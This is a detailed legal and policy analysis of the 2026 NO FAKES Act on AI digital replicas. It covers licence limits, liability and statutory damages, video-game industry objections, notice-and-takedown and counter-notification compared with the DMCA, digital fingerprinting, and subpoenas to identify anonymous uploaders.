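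A studio might also try to get around the rule. Read literally, the rule covers every licence of a living adult's replica, so a studio with an exclusive licence could not sublicense the replica to a game company until the actor signed again. But under the bill, a company that acquires the right to authorize replicas through a licence is also a right holder. The studio could argue that its own permission is therefore enough, a gap Congress could close by adding one sentence.

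Another weakness is that a judge might accept a click on "I agree" as a signature, since the bill requires only that the person sign. Someone contesting the removal of a video, by contrast, would need a physical signature witnessed by a notary. Rothman told Popp that the terms of service of X and Instagram are broad enough to let the companies make digital replicas of their users. Such general terms should still not count as a valid license under the bill, because they do not describe any particular use of a replica, but terms that spelled out the uses on the same screen might.

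Much therefore depends on the words "reasonably specific", which the bill does not define. Rothman asked in her essay whether "in audio-visual works" or promotions for a particular brand of soda would be specific enough. She thought neither should be, and that the requirement would be close to useless if both were. The first description would let a studio put the actor into any film, including a pornographic one. With the second, the actor would at least know what the replica will be selling, although not what it will say or do.

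The precise terms of a licence can decide a lawsuit. The rock band No Doubt agreed to appear as digital characters in a video game, then sued the publisher, Activision, over what it made the characters do. Rothman recounts that a court let the claim proceed because the uses went beyond the contracts. If the band had licensed any use in any game, it would probably have lost.

After a licence expired, the company could keep using an authorized replica contained in a recording, image or film, in line with the licence's terms. This rule makes sense because a studio would otherwise have to withdraw a finished film after ten years or pay whatever the actor demanded. But the wording refers to the continued use of the *replica*, so a company whose licence allowed "sequels" might claim that it could put the same replica into new ones. Rothman also warned that if a replica is itself eligible for copyright,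 which is an open question, its owner might rely on that to keep making new versions. Limiting the rule to works completed before the licence expired would protect the studio's investment just as well.

Continued use after a licence ends could harm children most. A licence for a 12-year-old would need a judge's approval and would end after five years, but a commercial made under it could still be running when she is 30.

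The rules on length, signature, description and court approval do not apply to a licence governed by a collective bargaining agreement that addresses digital replicas. The exemption is reasonable because a union can usually get better terms than a single actor, but it assumes that the union's terms are good. A future agreement could allow longer licences, or let the union approve uses without asking the member. Non-members, and union members who work for companies outside the agreement, would have only the statutory rules.

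Finally, the rules would apply only to future contracts. The reported text creates no liability for conduct under a licence or contract signed before enactment, and many people have already signed very broad ones. According to Mundy-Jackson's *How the Right of Publicity, Privacy, and Personhood Should Guide Judicial Skepticism*, contestants on *America's Got Talent* sign away their publicity rights forever, including for media not yet invented. The bill would not help them if the holder of those rights made replicas of them. It might even encourage companies to get more people to sign such contracts before it becomes law.

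### Whether voluntary deals show that consent works

There are many voluntary deals like those Lourd points to. Metaphysic created a younger likeness of Eminem for his "Houdini" video. Nine singers, including John Legend, Sia and Charlie Puth, let YouTube use their voices in Dream Track, a tool that generates new songs. Speechify, an app that reads text aloud, offers the voices of Snoop Dogg and Gwyneth Paltrow. Rothman lists these deals and considers them harmless because the companies disclosed the use of AI or were unlikely to fool anyone.

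The examples show that companies will pay for consent when they are selling a famous name. Speechify could hardly advertise Snoop Dogg's voice without his agreement. The examples are weaker evidence that a company will pay when it needs a pleasant voice and does not care whose it is. Lovo, for instance, sold Lehrman's and Sage's voices under invented names.

CAA has prepared for this market by storing digital scans of its clients' faces, bodies and voices. Clients can use the scans to offer authorized, high-quality replicas without giving a studio the master copy. The NO FAKES Act would do little to regulate the archive, since liability for replicas begins when someone makes one available to the public. The contract between the client and the agency would still determine who may open the files and what happens to them when the client leaves.

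The dispute over Sora 2 is a better test of Lourd's claim, because it began without an agreement. OpenAI released the video generator and its social media app in September 2025. Users could upload their own face and voice, let other people make videos with them and withdraw permission later. For copyrighted characters, OpenAI at first required owners to opt out, but after three days it switched to asking for permission in advance, according to Popp. The controls did not block every unauthorized use. Rothman described a Sora 2 video in which the actress Jenna Ortega, as her character Wednesday, talked to a character from the cartoon *Family Guy*. Rothman was sure that Ortega had not agreed to it.

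CAA publicly criticized Sora 2 in early October. Sora 2 had produced videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, and on 20 October OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, CAA, SAG-AFTRA and others. OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards for people who had not opted in. The statement also endorsed the NO FAKES Act.

Lourd can fairly cite this as evidence that an AI company can build a product around consent. It is also evidence that famous people can get results in about three weeks without a new statute. But Popp had heard of students in the Philadelphia area who secretly uploaded pictures of their teachers to make mocking videos. No agency was going to negotiate with OpenAI for those teachers, and Rothman doubted that the teachers would hire lawyers to sue their own students. A legal right to have such videos removed would help them more than a right to license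 their faces.

In November 2025, Warner Music settled its copyright lawsuits against Udio and Suno, two AI music generators, and agreed to work with both. The settlements show that the label consented to the use of what it owns, but they don't by themselves show that its singers agreed to have their voices imitated. The reported text would help, because under it Warner could not sign a replica licence for a living adult singer.

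Agreements can also end a dispute before a court clarifies the law. Voice actors who sued the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs in 2024 settled in November 2025, before any ruling. Few of the deals show what a fair price would be or whether the performer can veto a particular script, so a newcomer cannot learn much about what to ask for from knowing that Gwyneth Paltrow agreed to one.

### The objections to a right people can license

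Rothman's main objection is that a replica can be legally authorized even if the person in it never really approved it. She calls such replicas *deceptively-authorized* deepfakes. Someone might agree to one project, or sign a long contract without reading it, and later find their replica saying things they would have refused to say. The harm is the same as if a stranger had made the video, but the person can no longer sue.

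Rothman would prefer that living people could not transfer control of their identities at all. One objection is that adults should be free to sell what is theirs, and a retiring actor might want the money more than the control. When Popp raised this, she answered that the law does not let people sell their votes or sell themselves into slavery, even for a good price. These comparisons are too strong for a licence to use someone's voice in an audiobook, but work better against a permanent sale, which the bill forbids for the living. Rothman conceded that the 2025 version was much better than its predecessors, but it still let representatives sign for people.

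Rothman also thinks the bill neglects the public. If Hanks licensed his replica to a dentist, viewers might believe he had visited the clinic and recorded the advertisement himself. The NO FAKES Act would not prohibit this, since he consented, and it does not require anyone to label an authorized replica. She thinks the bill could lead to more deceptive replicas by creating a bigger market for them.

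This is a real omission, but it seems to justify adding a labelling rule rather than dropping the consent requirement. False advertising law would still apply to the dentist, but it would not cover everything, because it mostly concerns whether a celebrity endorses a product, not whether a recording is authentic. It is hard to predict whether the bill would lead to more deception. A clear right to license might attract investors to the business, while the threat of lawsuits would deter people who now publish replicas without asking.

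EFF worries more about who would profit. EFF's *NO FAKES Is NO GOOD for Internet Creators* predicted that studios and labels would "pay a pittance to starving artists" and then own their images. In June 2026, shortly before the committee amended the bill, EFF added that companies would almost certainly write this transfer into their standard contracts.

Under the NO FAKES Act, a studio could license a living performer's replica rights but not own them. A licence could last ten years at most, outside a union agreement, and would need the performer's signature. These limits would improve on the law in some states. Tennessee, for instance, treats the rights to a person's name, photograph, voice and likeness as freely assignable, so a singer there can sign them away permanently. Under the Act, a company that bought those rights after enactment would still need a new federal licence every ten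 years to publish new replicas while the singer is alive.

But EFF is right about bargaining power. Nothing in the reported text stops a studio from making a licence a condition of getting the part. An unknown actor who refuses can expect the studio to hire someone else, so requiring her signature does little to protect her. Record labels would also gain, because they could sue over replicas of artists they have under exclusive contract.

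The bill might also make harsh contracts easier to enforce. Mundy-Jackson argued that courts should refuse to enforce perpetual licences for AI-generated performances unless legislators tell them otherwise. If Congress set out the requirements for a valid licence, a judge would have less reason to be sceptical of one that met them. An actor would be protected against a licence for life, but she might no longer have an argument she could make today against a broad ten-year licence.

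On balance the limits look better than no limits, because companies have been collecting permanent releases without waiting for Congress. The limits would protect people more if, as Rothman suggested, the description had to cover each use separately or the person could approve uses that nobody had foreseen when they signed. She also proposed that a licence should be valid only if the person had a lawyer. That would suit a film star better than a freelancer, because a lawyer might cost more than a job like Sage's pays.

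## Who would be liable and what they would pay

The text that the U.S. Senate printed in June prohibits making an unauthorized digital replica available to the public and supplying a product or service for replicating specifically identified people without authorization. For either act, a defendant would be liable only if they also had some form of notice or knowledge. Using someone's replica without a valid licence would therefore not automatically make a person liable.

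### Making a replica public

The bill does not cover making a replica in private, so a man who generates a video of his favourite actress and never shows it to anyone would not violate it. The law firm Holland & Knight's statement that people would be liable if they "produce or distribute" a replica is therefore too broad. The Copyright Office had advised Congress to regulate sharing replicas with the public, not creating them alone, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues “Digital Replica” Report Finding Urgent Need*.

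The bill covers people who make a replica public, such as by posting a video online, and companies that supply recordings to music services. A distributor that knowingly delivers a song in a singer's cloned voice to Spotify could therefore be liable, as well as the person who made the song.

The word "public" probably excludes one of the most feared uses of voice cloning. A caller who imitates a grandson's voice to ask his grandmother for money is speaking only to her. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), a press release from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, quotes the senator, a lead sponsor, as saying that AI should not give scammers "a free pass". The bill would help against fraudulent advertisements but do little about fraudulent phone calls.

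Group chats are harder to classify, because the reported text does not define "public". Copyright law treats a showing as public if it reaches a substantial number of people outside a normal circle of family and acquaintances. If judges applied that test, a fake video of a teacher in a chat of five friends would be private, but one in a chat for the whole school might be public.

### Supplying a tool

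A product or service would be illegal if it met any one of three tests:

- Its primary design is to produce replicas of specifically identified people without authorization.
- It has only limited commercially significant use apart from that.
- Its supplier markets it for that purpose, or knowingly works with someone who does.

The tests closely follow the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on tools for breaking copy protection, so judges could draw on more than two decades of cases.

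A model trained to reproduce one actress's face and offered for download without her permission would fail the first test. A general-purpose image or voice model would normally pass all three because it is not built around particular people and has many other uses. The bill also protects the supplier of a lawful tool from liability for what its users publish. If someone used a general voice generator to clone a singer's voice and posted a song made with it, she could sue the user but not the company that supplied the generator.

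A company could lose this protection through its own advertising. One that promoted its generator as a way to make Drake sing anything would fail the marketing test, even if its model were the same as its competitors'. The protection covers only supplying the tool, so a company that shows its users' videos in a public feed, as OpenAI did with Sora 2, would need to follow the rules for platforms too.

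Liability is less clear for the maker of an app that clones any voice from a short sample. The maker could argue that the app is not aimed at a specifically identified person. A victim could reply that the user identifies the person by uploading the sample. The reported text does not specify who must identify the person. The maker's reading seems more natural, but it would exempt some products used mainly to copy people without their consent.

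Lovo would have been another difficult case. It knew whose voices it had cloned, but it sold them under invented names as part of a larger service. The actors might have done better by suing over the public samples of their cloned voices, because those samples would themselves be replicas.

Tennessee already has a similar rule in its ELVIS Act, a 2024 law on voices and likenesses. It covers a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness without consent, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). The federal bill would make marketing a separate ground for liability, so a supplier that advertised a tool for the illegal use could be liable even if the tool had other uses.

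### What a defendant would have to know

A platform that hosts user uploads would not be liable until its agent had received a valid notice or a court order identifying the material as an unauthorized replica, unless it had deliberately avoided receiving one. Blackburn's office describes the rule more loosely, as liability for platforms that have "knowledge". Under the reported text, a platform would not become liable just because a moderator recognized a fake Hanks advertisement and left it up.

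Requiring notice makes sense for authorization, since a moderator can't know what Hanks has agreed to, but less sense for an advertisement that is obviously a scam. The rule also seems to protect a video platform's own conduct. It covers only material from users or other third parties for music services and services that register voluntarily, but has no such limit for platforms that mainly host uploads. A video platform that made its own fake celebrity advertisement could argue that it owed nothing until the celebrity sent a notice. The drafters probably did not intend this, and Congress could easily correct it.

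Everyone else is liable only if they have actual knowledge, or willfully avoid learning, that the material is a digital replica and that the right holder did not authorize its use. Jenner & Block noted that the Copyright Office had recommended requiring actual knowledge of both. A woman who shares the dental advertisement because she thinks Hanks recorded it would not be liable, nor would a dentist whose advertising agency convinced him that Hanks had agreed. The dentist might be liable if he suspected the agency was lying and avoided asking for the contract.

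An individual or company that is not an online service would also be exempt if, on learning of the violation, it removed the material as soon as technologically and practically feasible. The dentist could avoid liability by withdrawing the advertisement when Hanks's lawyer called, and Hanks would get no money for the weeks it ran. The exemption should not help the person who made the fake, because he knew about it from the start.

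A satirist is in a more awkward position because she knows that her video is a replica and that the politician in it did not agree. If a court later decides that the video does not qualify as satire, she would still meet the knowledge requirement, even if she honestly believed that it did qualify. She might still use the exemption for prompt removal by arguing that she learned of a *violation* only when the court rejected her defence. The wording gives this argument some support, but not enough for her to publish with much confidence.

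### Accidental lookalikes and disclaimers

The Judiciary Committee added the defence for purely coincidental resemblance. Roll Call described it as covering non-famous people, which is roughly right. It applies only if the person lacks public recognition or their voice or likeness has no commercial value.

A defendant who proves that a resemblance is coincidental would have a defence unless the person is both publicly recognized and commercially valuable. If a film studio invents a soldier who happens to look like a plumber in Ohio, the plumber would have no claim, but a film star with the same face might. A freelance voice actor such as Linnea Sage could lose a case over a coincidental soundalike even though she earns her living with her voice, because the public does not know who she is. The defence would not have helped Lovo, which made its clones from the actors' own recordings.

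The knowledge requirement already protects a studio that does not know the plumber exists. Once he complains, the studio can no longer say it was unaware of the resemblance, and without the defence it might have to withdraw the film or pay him.

AI generators make coincidence harder to prove. A model trained on millions of photographs may produce a face that closely resembles a person in one of them, even if nobody asked for that person. The user would call this an accident, but the photograph may have helped cause the resemblance. The reported text gives judges no guidance on whether such a resemblance is "purely coincidental".

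A standard notice that any resemblance to real people is accidental would not count as evidence for the defence. Labelling a replica as AI-generated or unauthorized would not protect a defendant from liability either, because the right is based on consent. Viewers would know the video is fake, but the person in it would still not have agreed to it.

### Who could sue

The person depicted or anyone else who holds the right to authorize replicas, such as an heir or a company with a licence, could sue. A parent or guardian could sue for a child under 18. Plaintiffs would have three years from when they discovered the violation, or should have discovered it, compared with one year under the New York law that Lehrman and Sage used. No government agency is among those who could sue, so people would have to enforce the right themselves.

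Record labels would get their own right to sue. A company could sue over a replica involving a *sound recording artist* if it has an exclusive contract for the artist's recording services or an exclusive licence to distribute the artist's recordings. Tennessee's law has a similar provision, according to Roll Call.

The argument for this provision is that a label has lawyers and loses sales when a cloned song competes with real ones, while a new singer may not be able to afford to sue. But the bill does not require the label to ask her before suing. If she liked her fans' AI covers but had not authorized them, her label could still sue the fans. She could prevent this by authorizing the covers, unless she had already given the label an exclusive licence over her replicas.

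The label's right also extends beyond cloned songs to any replica "involving" the artist, which could include a silent video of a singer advertising insurance. The definition of a sound recording artist includes anyone who performs in sound recordings for economic gain, so an audiobook publisher with an exclusive licence might also hold this right. A film studio has no equivalent right and would need a replica licence from the actor.

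The reported text does not specify how a singer and her label would divide the money if both sued over one song. "Heart on My Sleeve" imitated two singers, so a similar song could lead both singers and their labels to sue.

### What a losing defendant would pay

Winning plaintiffs could choose *statutory damages*, sums fixed by law that they can recover without proving how much they lost. The amount would depend on who the defendant is and, for platforms, on whether they made a good faith effort to meet their obligations.

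| Defendant | For publishing a replica | For supplying a prohibited tool |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 per product or service |
| Company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product or service |
| Online service that made a good faith effort | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product or service |
| Online service that did not | $5,000 per display, copy, transmission or instance, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 per product or service |

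Suppose there are 200 instances of a fake advertisement online. An individual who uploaded it would owe at least $5,000, because an individual's liability depends on the number of works, not the number of instances. A company that is not a platform would owe at least $25,000. So would a platform that made a good faith effort to comply but is still liable, perhaps because it removed the advertisement too slowly. For a platform that made no such effort, 200 instances at $5,000 each would come to $1 million, but the cap, which it would reach at 150 instances, reduces this to $750,000.

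It might reach the cap much sooner. The list includes displays and transmissions, and a court could count each view as a separate violation. A single upload with 150 views would then cost as much as 150 separate uploads. Byte Back gives the range of statutory damages as $5,000 to $25,000, which leaves out the tier that platforms have most reason to fear. A platform that mainly hosts user uploads would be presumed to belong in that tier, unless it proved otherwise, if it failed to register an agent for complaints within 90 days after the law takes effect.

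A website whose primary function is to supply prohibited cloning tools does not count as an online service, so that it cannot use the platforms' safe harbor. But this also puts it in the $25,000 tier, while a general app store that ignored its obligations could owe $750,000 for offering the same tool. If Congress wants to deter the worst suppliers, it should make them liable for the larger sum.

Under the reported text, the minimum for individuals would be $5,000, much higher than the $750 that California's publicity statute guarantees. The minimum would also be inflexible, whereas a judge in an ordinary copyright case can choose an amount between $750 and $30,000 per work. A teenager who posted a mocking replica of a teacher would owe at least $5,000 however many people watched it, and at least $50,000 for ten different videos. This might persuade a lawyer to take the teacher's case, but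 it seems harsh for a schoolchild.

A plaintiff who could prove a larger loss would recover that amount instead, plus any of the defendant's profits from the replica not already counted in the loss. An actor who normally charges $500,000 to appear in an advertisement could argue that an advertiser who used his replica owes him at least that much. Most private people's losses would be hard to calculate, so the fixed sums would matter more to them.

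A court could also order the defendant to stop. It could award punitive damages, with no stated maximum, for willful conduct if the plaintiff proved that the defendant acted with malice or fraud, or knew or deliberately avoided knowing that the conduct broke the law. A winning plaintiff would always recover reasonable legal fees, but a winning defendant would recover them only if the court found that the plaintiff had not sued in good faith.

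A platform that makes an honest mistake would owe only actual damages if it has registered an agent and has an *objectively reasonable belief* that the material is not a digital replica. For example, a platform could reasonably think that the slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi falls outside the definition because it is an edit of real footage. This limit on damages does not cover a reasonable belief that the person consented or that the video is satire. A platform that left up a realistic parody and turned out to be wrong could owe the full statutory sum, though satire is probably where platforms would most need the protection.

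### The dispute with the video game industry

On 9 June 2026, before the committee amended the bill, the Entertainment Software Association, the video game industry's trade group, wrote to the committee's leaders to object. *ESA Sends Letter to U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) argued that people might sue because they happened to resemble a game character. Games can contain thousands of background characters, so even a low chance of resemblance to any one of them could add up. The association expected its members to win most such cases, but thought the cost of fighting them would be "economically devastating".

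ITIF, a technology policy think tank, wants Congress to pass the bill but with a narrower definition of a digital replica. It also feared that publishers would restrict the tools that let players design their own characters, to avoid lawsuits. *The NO FAKES Act Needs Changes to Protect Video Games* gave the example of a player of *The Sims* who creates a character closely resembling a real person.

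The objection about tools was weak from the start, because the bill as introduced limited the rule to products aimed at specifically identified people and protected suppliers of other tools from liability for what users made. The character editor in *The Sims* can produce almost any face, so the rule would not normally reach it. Tools for building lifelike fictional characters, which Mondaq warned the bill could also reach, are not designed to copy identified people either.

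The association had a stronger case about lookalikes, and the committee responded with the defence for coincidental resemblance. The introduced text had also listed games as an example of "user uploaded material". The committee's exclusion of player-made material comes from the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), which Blackburn and Senator Chris Coons, the bill's main sponsor, proposed.

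Player-made characters alone would not turn a game into a platform with a duty to look for further copies of a replica. But if a woman showed the publisher that a player had put a realistic copy of her in a public area of the game, the publisher would have actual knowledge and would need to remove the character promptly. The player who made the copy could still be liable. A video site would probably have to treat a posted recording of the character like any other upload.

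At the committee meeting, Senator Alex Padilla of California called the updated bill much improved, but he listed video game developers among those whose obligations still needed attention, Roll Call reported. On 29 June, five days after the reported text appeared, the Entertainment Software Association's *ESA House Judiciary IP Subcommittee Letter* (2026) objected to the bill "in both the House and Senate". Most of its complaints repeated the earlier letter almost word for word, including the one about coincidental resemblance. The letter did not mention the new defence, so it is unclear what the association thought was wrong with it.

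The defence does not cover resemblance to famous people. Lindsay Lohan lost a New York lawsuit over a game character because the court did not think the character was recognizably her. A developer in that position could make the same argument under the NO FAKES Act, which requires a replica to be readily identifiable. But if a judge thought the character did look like her, the developer could not escape liability by proving that the resemblance was accidental.

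A developer might also have to go to court to prove coincidence, and it would usually pay its own lawyers even if it won. The association's prediction of devastation still seems exaggerated, because most people who resemble a background character will never notice, and those who sue must show that others can readily identify them. Extending the defence to famous people would remove much of the remaining risk. Developers who had copied a star would gain little from it, since they would still have to convince a court that the likeness was purely coincidental.

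## How a replica would be removed or restored

A platform could avoid the damages by following the bill's removal procedure. The drafters modelled the procedure on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), and most of their changes favour the person who wants something taken down.

### The copyright model

Lawyers call this procedure *notice and takedown*. *Court Greenlights Jehovah's Witnesses' Unmasking of Online Critic* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, traces the model to *RTC v. Netcom*, a 1995 case that arose when the Church of Scientology pursued an online critic. Congress wrote the model into copyright law three years later, in the DMCA.

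Under *Title 17* of the U.S. Code, a site that stores users' uploads owes no damages for infringing material if it meets certain conditions. It must not know about the infringement or profit directly from infringement it can control, and it must remove the material "expeditiously" after a proper notice. The uploader can reply with a *counter-notification*, a formal statement that the site removed the material by mistake. The site forwards the counter-notification to the complainant and restores the material 10 to 14 business days later, unless the complainant has gone to court.

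The DMCA encourages restoration but does not require it. A site that removes something in good faith is protected from the uploader's legal claims, but loses that protection if it ignores a valid counter-notification. This incentive is fairly weak, because most platforms' terms of service let them remove almost anything.

Christopher Mohr, who heads the Software & Information Industry Association, whose members include both publishers and platforms, argued in his *Written Testimony* (2026) to a House subcommittee that some complaints have no merit, that platforms should not have to judge which ones, and that counter-notifications address both problems. Earlier versions of the NO FAKES Act had no counter-notification step. EFF objected to one of them because an uploader would have had to go to court within 14 days. The law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) calls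 the counter-notification process the most significant change in this year's bill.

### One parody video, day by day

Suppose a comedian posts a realistic AI video mocking a city's mayor. The bill may well exempt the video as parody, but the removal procedure starts before anyone has decided whether the exemption applies.

On day 0 the mayor sends a notice to the agent the platform has registered with the Copyright Office. She must sign the notice, identify herself, give her contact details, and say which video she means and where to find it. She must also state that she believes in good faith that the video is an unauthorized replica and that none of the bill's exclusions for news, parody and similar uses applies. She doesn't need evidence or a lawyer.

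The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a digital rights group, feared that the previous version of the bill might let almost anyone have a replica removed. Its letter gave the example of an AI video that Donald Trump posted during the 2024 campaign, which purported to show Kamala Harris speaking in front of a Soviet flag. The reported text limits notices to the right holder, people authorized to act for the right holder, and others who could sue, such as a singer's record label.

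However, the platform would have to take much of this on trust. An agent must state under penalty of perjury that he may act for the mayor, but someone who signs as the mayor herself does not have to swear to anything. An impostor could therefore get the pothole video removed without committing perjury. The DMCA, by contrast, requires a sworn statement of authority from everyone who sends a notice.

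The platform must remove the video "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible" for that platform, and promptly tell both sides. The bill sets no fixed deadline like the 48 hours in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A large company could probably remove the video within hours, while a hobbyist who runs a forum alone might reasonably take longer. The platform could decide that the video is parody and leave it up, but it would risk heavy damages if a court disagreed.

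Once the platform has processed the notice, it must also remove matching copies that people upload later. *NO FAKES, Real Censorship* (Inserra, 2026), a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes this duty as covering all current and future copies. That is correct for future copies, but if fans had already reposted the video 40 times, the mayor would have to identify those copies in a notice. She would also have to complain separately to every other platform. Search engines, app stores and cloud services that register an agent need to remove only the items or links she identifies.

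On day 3 the comedian files a counter-notification. The platform may restore the video no sooner than 14 days after receiving the counter-notification, so the earliest date is day 17. The earliest date would be the same under the DMCA if the notice arrived on a Monday and there were no public holidays.

| Day | NO FAKES Act | DMCA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Notice arrives, and the platform removes the video as soon as feasible | Notice arrives, and the platform removes the video expeditiously |
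| After processing | The platform removes matching new uploads | No such duty |
| 3 | Notarized counter-notification arrives | Counter-notification arrives, and an electronic signature is enough |
| 17 | Earliest restoration, if the platform chooses to restore | Earliest restoration |
| 23 | No latest date | Latest restoration for a platform that wants protection from the uploader's claims |

The wait is a problem under either law because a video reported two weeks before an election would return after the vote. The bigger difference is that the bill applies the restoration rules only to a platform that "opts to replace the removed material". A platform therefore keeps its safe harbor whether it restores the video on schedule or never restores it. Reading counter-notifications takes staff time, while leaving the video down takes almost none. A comedian with millions of followers may be able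 to persuade the platform to restore a video, but a student with 200 probably could not. Inserra's objection to this rule is convincing, and Congress could meet it by making restoration a condition of the safe harbor.

The mayor can also stop the restoration just by filing a lawsuit. The bill does not specify how long the video must then stay down. Inserra assumes it would stay down until the court rules, which could take years.

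The bill is more lenient toward repeat infringers than the DMCA, which requires sites to have a policy of closing their accounts. The bill requires such a policy only from services that register voluntarily, such as cloud storage companies. A video platform could still close the comedian's account under its own rules.

Mohr pointed out that the counter-notification procedure covers only online services as the bill defines them. Most film streaming services and video game stores would not be covered unless they registered. They could still be liable once they knew about an unauthorized replica, so they would have reason to remove disputed material. The person who made the material would have no formal way to contest its removal.

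### How a platform would recognize copies

The bill lets each platform choose how to compute a *digital fingerprint*, an identifier that allows it to recognize later uploads of the same material. The simplest method is a cryptographic hash, a short number that a program computes from all the data in a file. One common formula, SHA-256, produces 256 binary digits for a file of any length. Identical files get the same hash, and different files practically never do, because there are 2^256 possible results.

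But changing a single bit of the file changes about half of the hash's digits. If someone trims one frame from the pothole video, adds a caption or saves it at a lower quality, the new file's hash won't match the old one, and the platform will miss the copy.

Perceptual matching instead compares how material looks or sounds. One basic method shrinks a frame to eight rows of nine grey pixels, then records a one or a zero for whether each pixel is brighter than the one to its right. This gives eight digits per row, or 64 in total. Compression or a small caption usually changes only a few of them, so the platform treats two frames as a match if few enough digits differ.

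A looser cutoff would catch copies that had been edited more heavily, but it would also produce more false matches. If unrelated frames produced random digits, they would differ in about 32 places on average. The chance that two of them differed in ten places or fewer would be about 1 in 100 million, while the chance that they differed in 16 or fewer would be about 1 in 26,000. A platform that compared a million unrelated frames with one fingerprint would therefore expect practically no false matches with a cutoff of ten and about 39 with a cutoff of 16.

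Real frames are not random, which makes the problem worse. Two videos of the mayor at the same lectern look very similar at this resolution. If someone made a fake by changing only her lips and voice in a genuine speech, a loose visual match could also block the original, which is the best evidence that the other video is fake. Commercial systems make fewer of these mistakes because they compare many frames along with the sound, but they still need a cutoff.

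The reported text favours strict matching, because a fingerprint must be unique enough to make it "effectively certain that such piece of material will not be misidentified as a match" for something else. An exact hash easily meets this standard, but a loose perceptual match probably does not. Platforms would only have to look for copies of material that someone has already reported, so EFF exaggerated when it wrote in June 2026 that the bill would essentially require filters for "anything that might be a digital replica".

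The bill's rule on monitoring supports this reading. "Except as expressly provided" in the removal conditions, a platform has no duty to "monitor the online service for, or affirmatively seek facts about, any digital replica". The exception is narrow, but a platform would still need to check every new upload against its list of fingerprints.

Victims may have more reason to complain about the fingerprint rule than platforms do. A platform could comply fully by using exact hashes and still let through every copy trimmed by a frame. The victim would then have to send a new notice for each one.

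A more accurate matching system would not prevent mistakes in the original notice. YouTube's Content ID compares uploads with reference files that copyright owners supply. According to Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, a news channel supplied public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover, and Content ID then made claims against other channels that used the footage, including NASA's own. The system had matched the footage correctly, but the news channel did not own it. Under the NO FAKES Act, a mistaken notice about a parody could similarly affect everyone who reposted the parody.

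### What each side has to sign

The bill asks much more of the comedian than of the mayor.

| | Person who wants the video removed | Person who posted it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Physical or electronic | Physical, in front of a notary |
| Statement about the video | In good faith | In good faith and under penalty of perjury |
| Explanation | None | A short one, if claiming an exclusion or another defence |
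| Agreement to be sued in federal court | No | Yes |
| Penalty for knowing misrepresentation | $25,000, or losses and legal costs if higher | The same |

Under the DMCA, an electronic signature is enough for both sides. Mohr saw "no plausible justification for the disparity" in the bill, since federal law already lets people sign statements under penalty of perjury without a notary. One argument for some kind of identity check is that, without it, a scammer whose fake Hanks advertisement is removed could send a counter-notification under a false name, and Hanks would then have to sue to keep the advertisement down. But impostors can also send takedown notices, and the bill requires no identity check for those notices.

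Notaries usually don't charge much. The inconvenience of using one matters more, especially for someone who has to contest several removals. Many states let notaries work by video link, but the bill requires them to witness or attest to the signature in person.

People already have trouble with the simpler copyright form. According to Google, YouTube forwarded to complainants only 21.4 percent of the counter-notifications that followed removals in the second half of 2023. It rejects those that lack required details, such as an address, or that do not explain why the uploader may use the material. Some deserved rejection, because "I gave credit to the copyright owner" is not a defence. But a notary requirement would also exclude people who have a good defence but not the patience to see a notary.

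The introduced text, like the DMCA, had foreign uploaders agree to be sued wherever the platform could be found in the United States. The committee changed this to wherever the *uploader* could be found there, so a scammer who never enters the country might not be agreeing to be sued anywhere. His victim could still get the video removed again by filing a suit, but she would have more difficulty getting money from him.

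### Penalties for false notices

The bill gives wrongly accused uploaders more than copyright law does. Under the DMCA, someone who knowingly misrepresents a claim owes only the resulting damages, including legal fees, so a comedian who earned nothing from a video has little to recover. The bill sets a minimum of $25,000 per notice. It also treats failing to consider in good faith whether an exclusion applies as a knowing misrepresentation, so a mayor who wanted the comedian's video removed would have to consider whether it was parody.

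EFF thinks that these provisions "lack the teeth required to deter a malicious actor". That criticism seems too harsh for an identifiable complainant who is able to pay, since $25,000 is a lot to pay for one careless notice. It is more convincing for impostors, because the comedian would first have to find them. The penalty also doesn't apply to honest mistakes. If the mayor considers the parody exclusion and wrongly decides that it doesn't apply, she owes nothing, even though the video was lawful and the platform removed it.

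The same penalty could frighten the comedian. If he considers the exclusion honestly but misjudges it, he should be safe from the $25,000, but he would have to trust a court to believe him. A recent copyright case suggests he could be liable even if the video were never restored. *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* (2026), also on Eric Goldman's blog, discusses an uploader called Rapkin, who argued that his counter-notifications had caused no damage because YouTube had not restored the videos. The court let the claim proceed, reasoning that the threat of restoration was enough. Under the NO FAKES Act, the plaintiff could claim the minimum without showing any loss.

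### Finding out who posted it

If the comedian had posted the video anonymously, the mayor could ask the clerk of any federal district court for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify him. She would file a copy of her notice, a draft of the subpoena and a sworn declaration that she wants his identity only to protect her rights under the bill. If the papers were in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena. She would not need to file a lawsuit first, and no judge would consider whether the video is lawful.

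The DMCA has almost the same rule. Inserra objects that this rule was meant for commercial copyright disputes, while the NO FAKES Act would extend it to a great deal of political and personal speech. He fears for whistleblowers, critics of governments and people who help others escape abuse. Courts normally require more before they unmask an anonymous speaker. Standards vary, but he writes that they include strong evidence, a balancing of both sides' interests, or both.

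Organizations can use DMCA subpoenas to identify their critics. In 2026 the Jehovah's Witnesses sought one to make Cloudflare, a company that provides security and other services to websites, identify an online critic. The critic argued that fair use protected the material. The court found that defence too weak and allowed the subpoena, according to Eric Goldman's blog, which predicted an appeal. Techdirt (2026), a technology news site, accuses the organization of using such subpoenas against dissenting members since at least 2019.

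The critic in this case was able to argue fair use before a judge, so Inserra goes too far when he writes that people would have "no opportunity to defend themselves". But a user can do this only if they hear about the subpoena in time, and the bill does not require the platform to tell them. A company such as Cloudflare could avoid these subpoenas by not registering an agent, since it would then probably not count as an online service.

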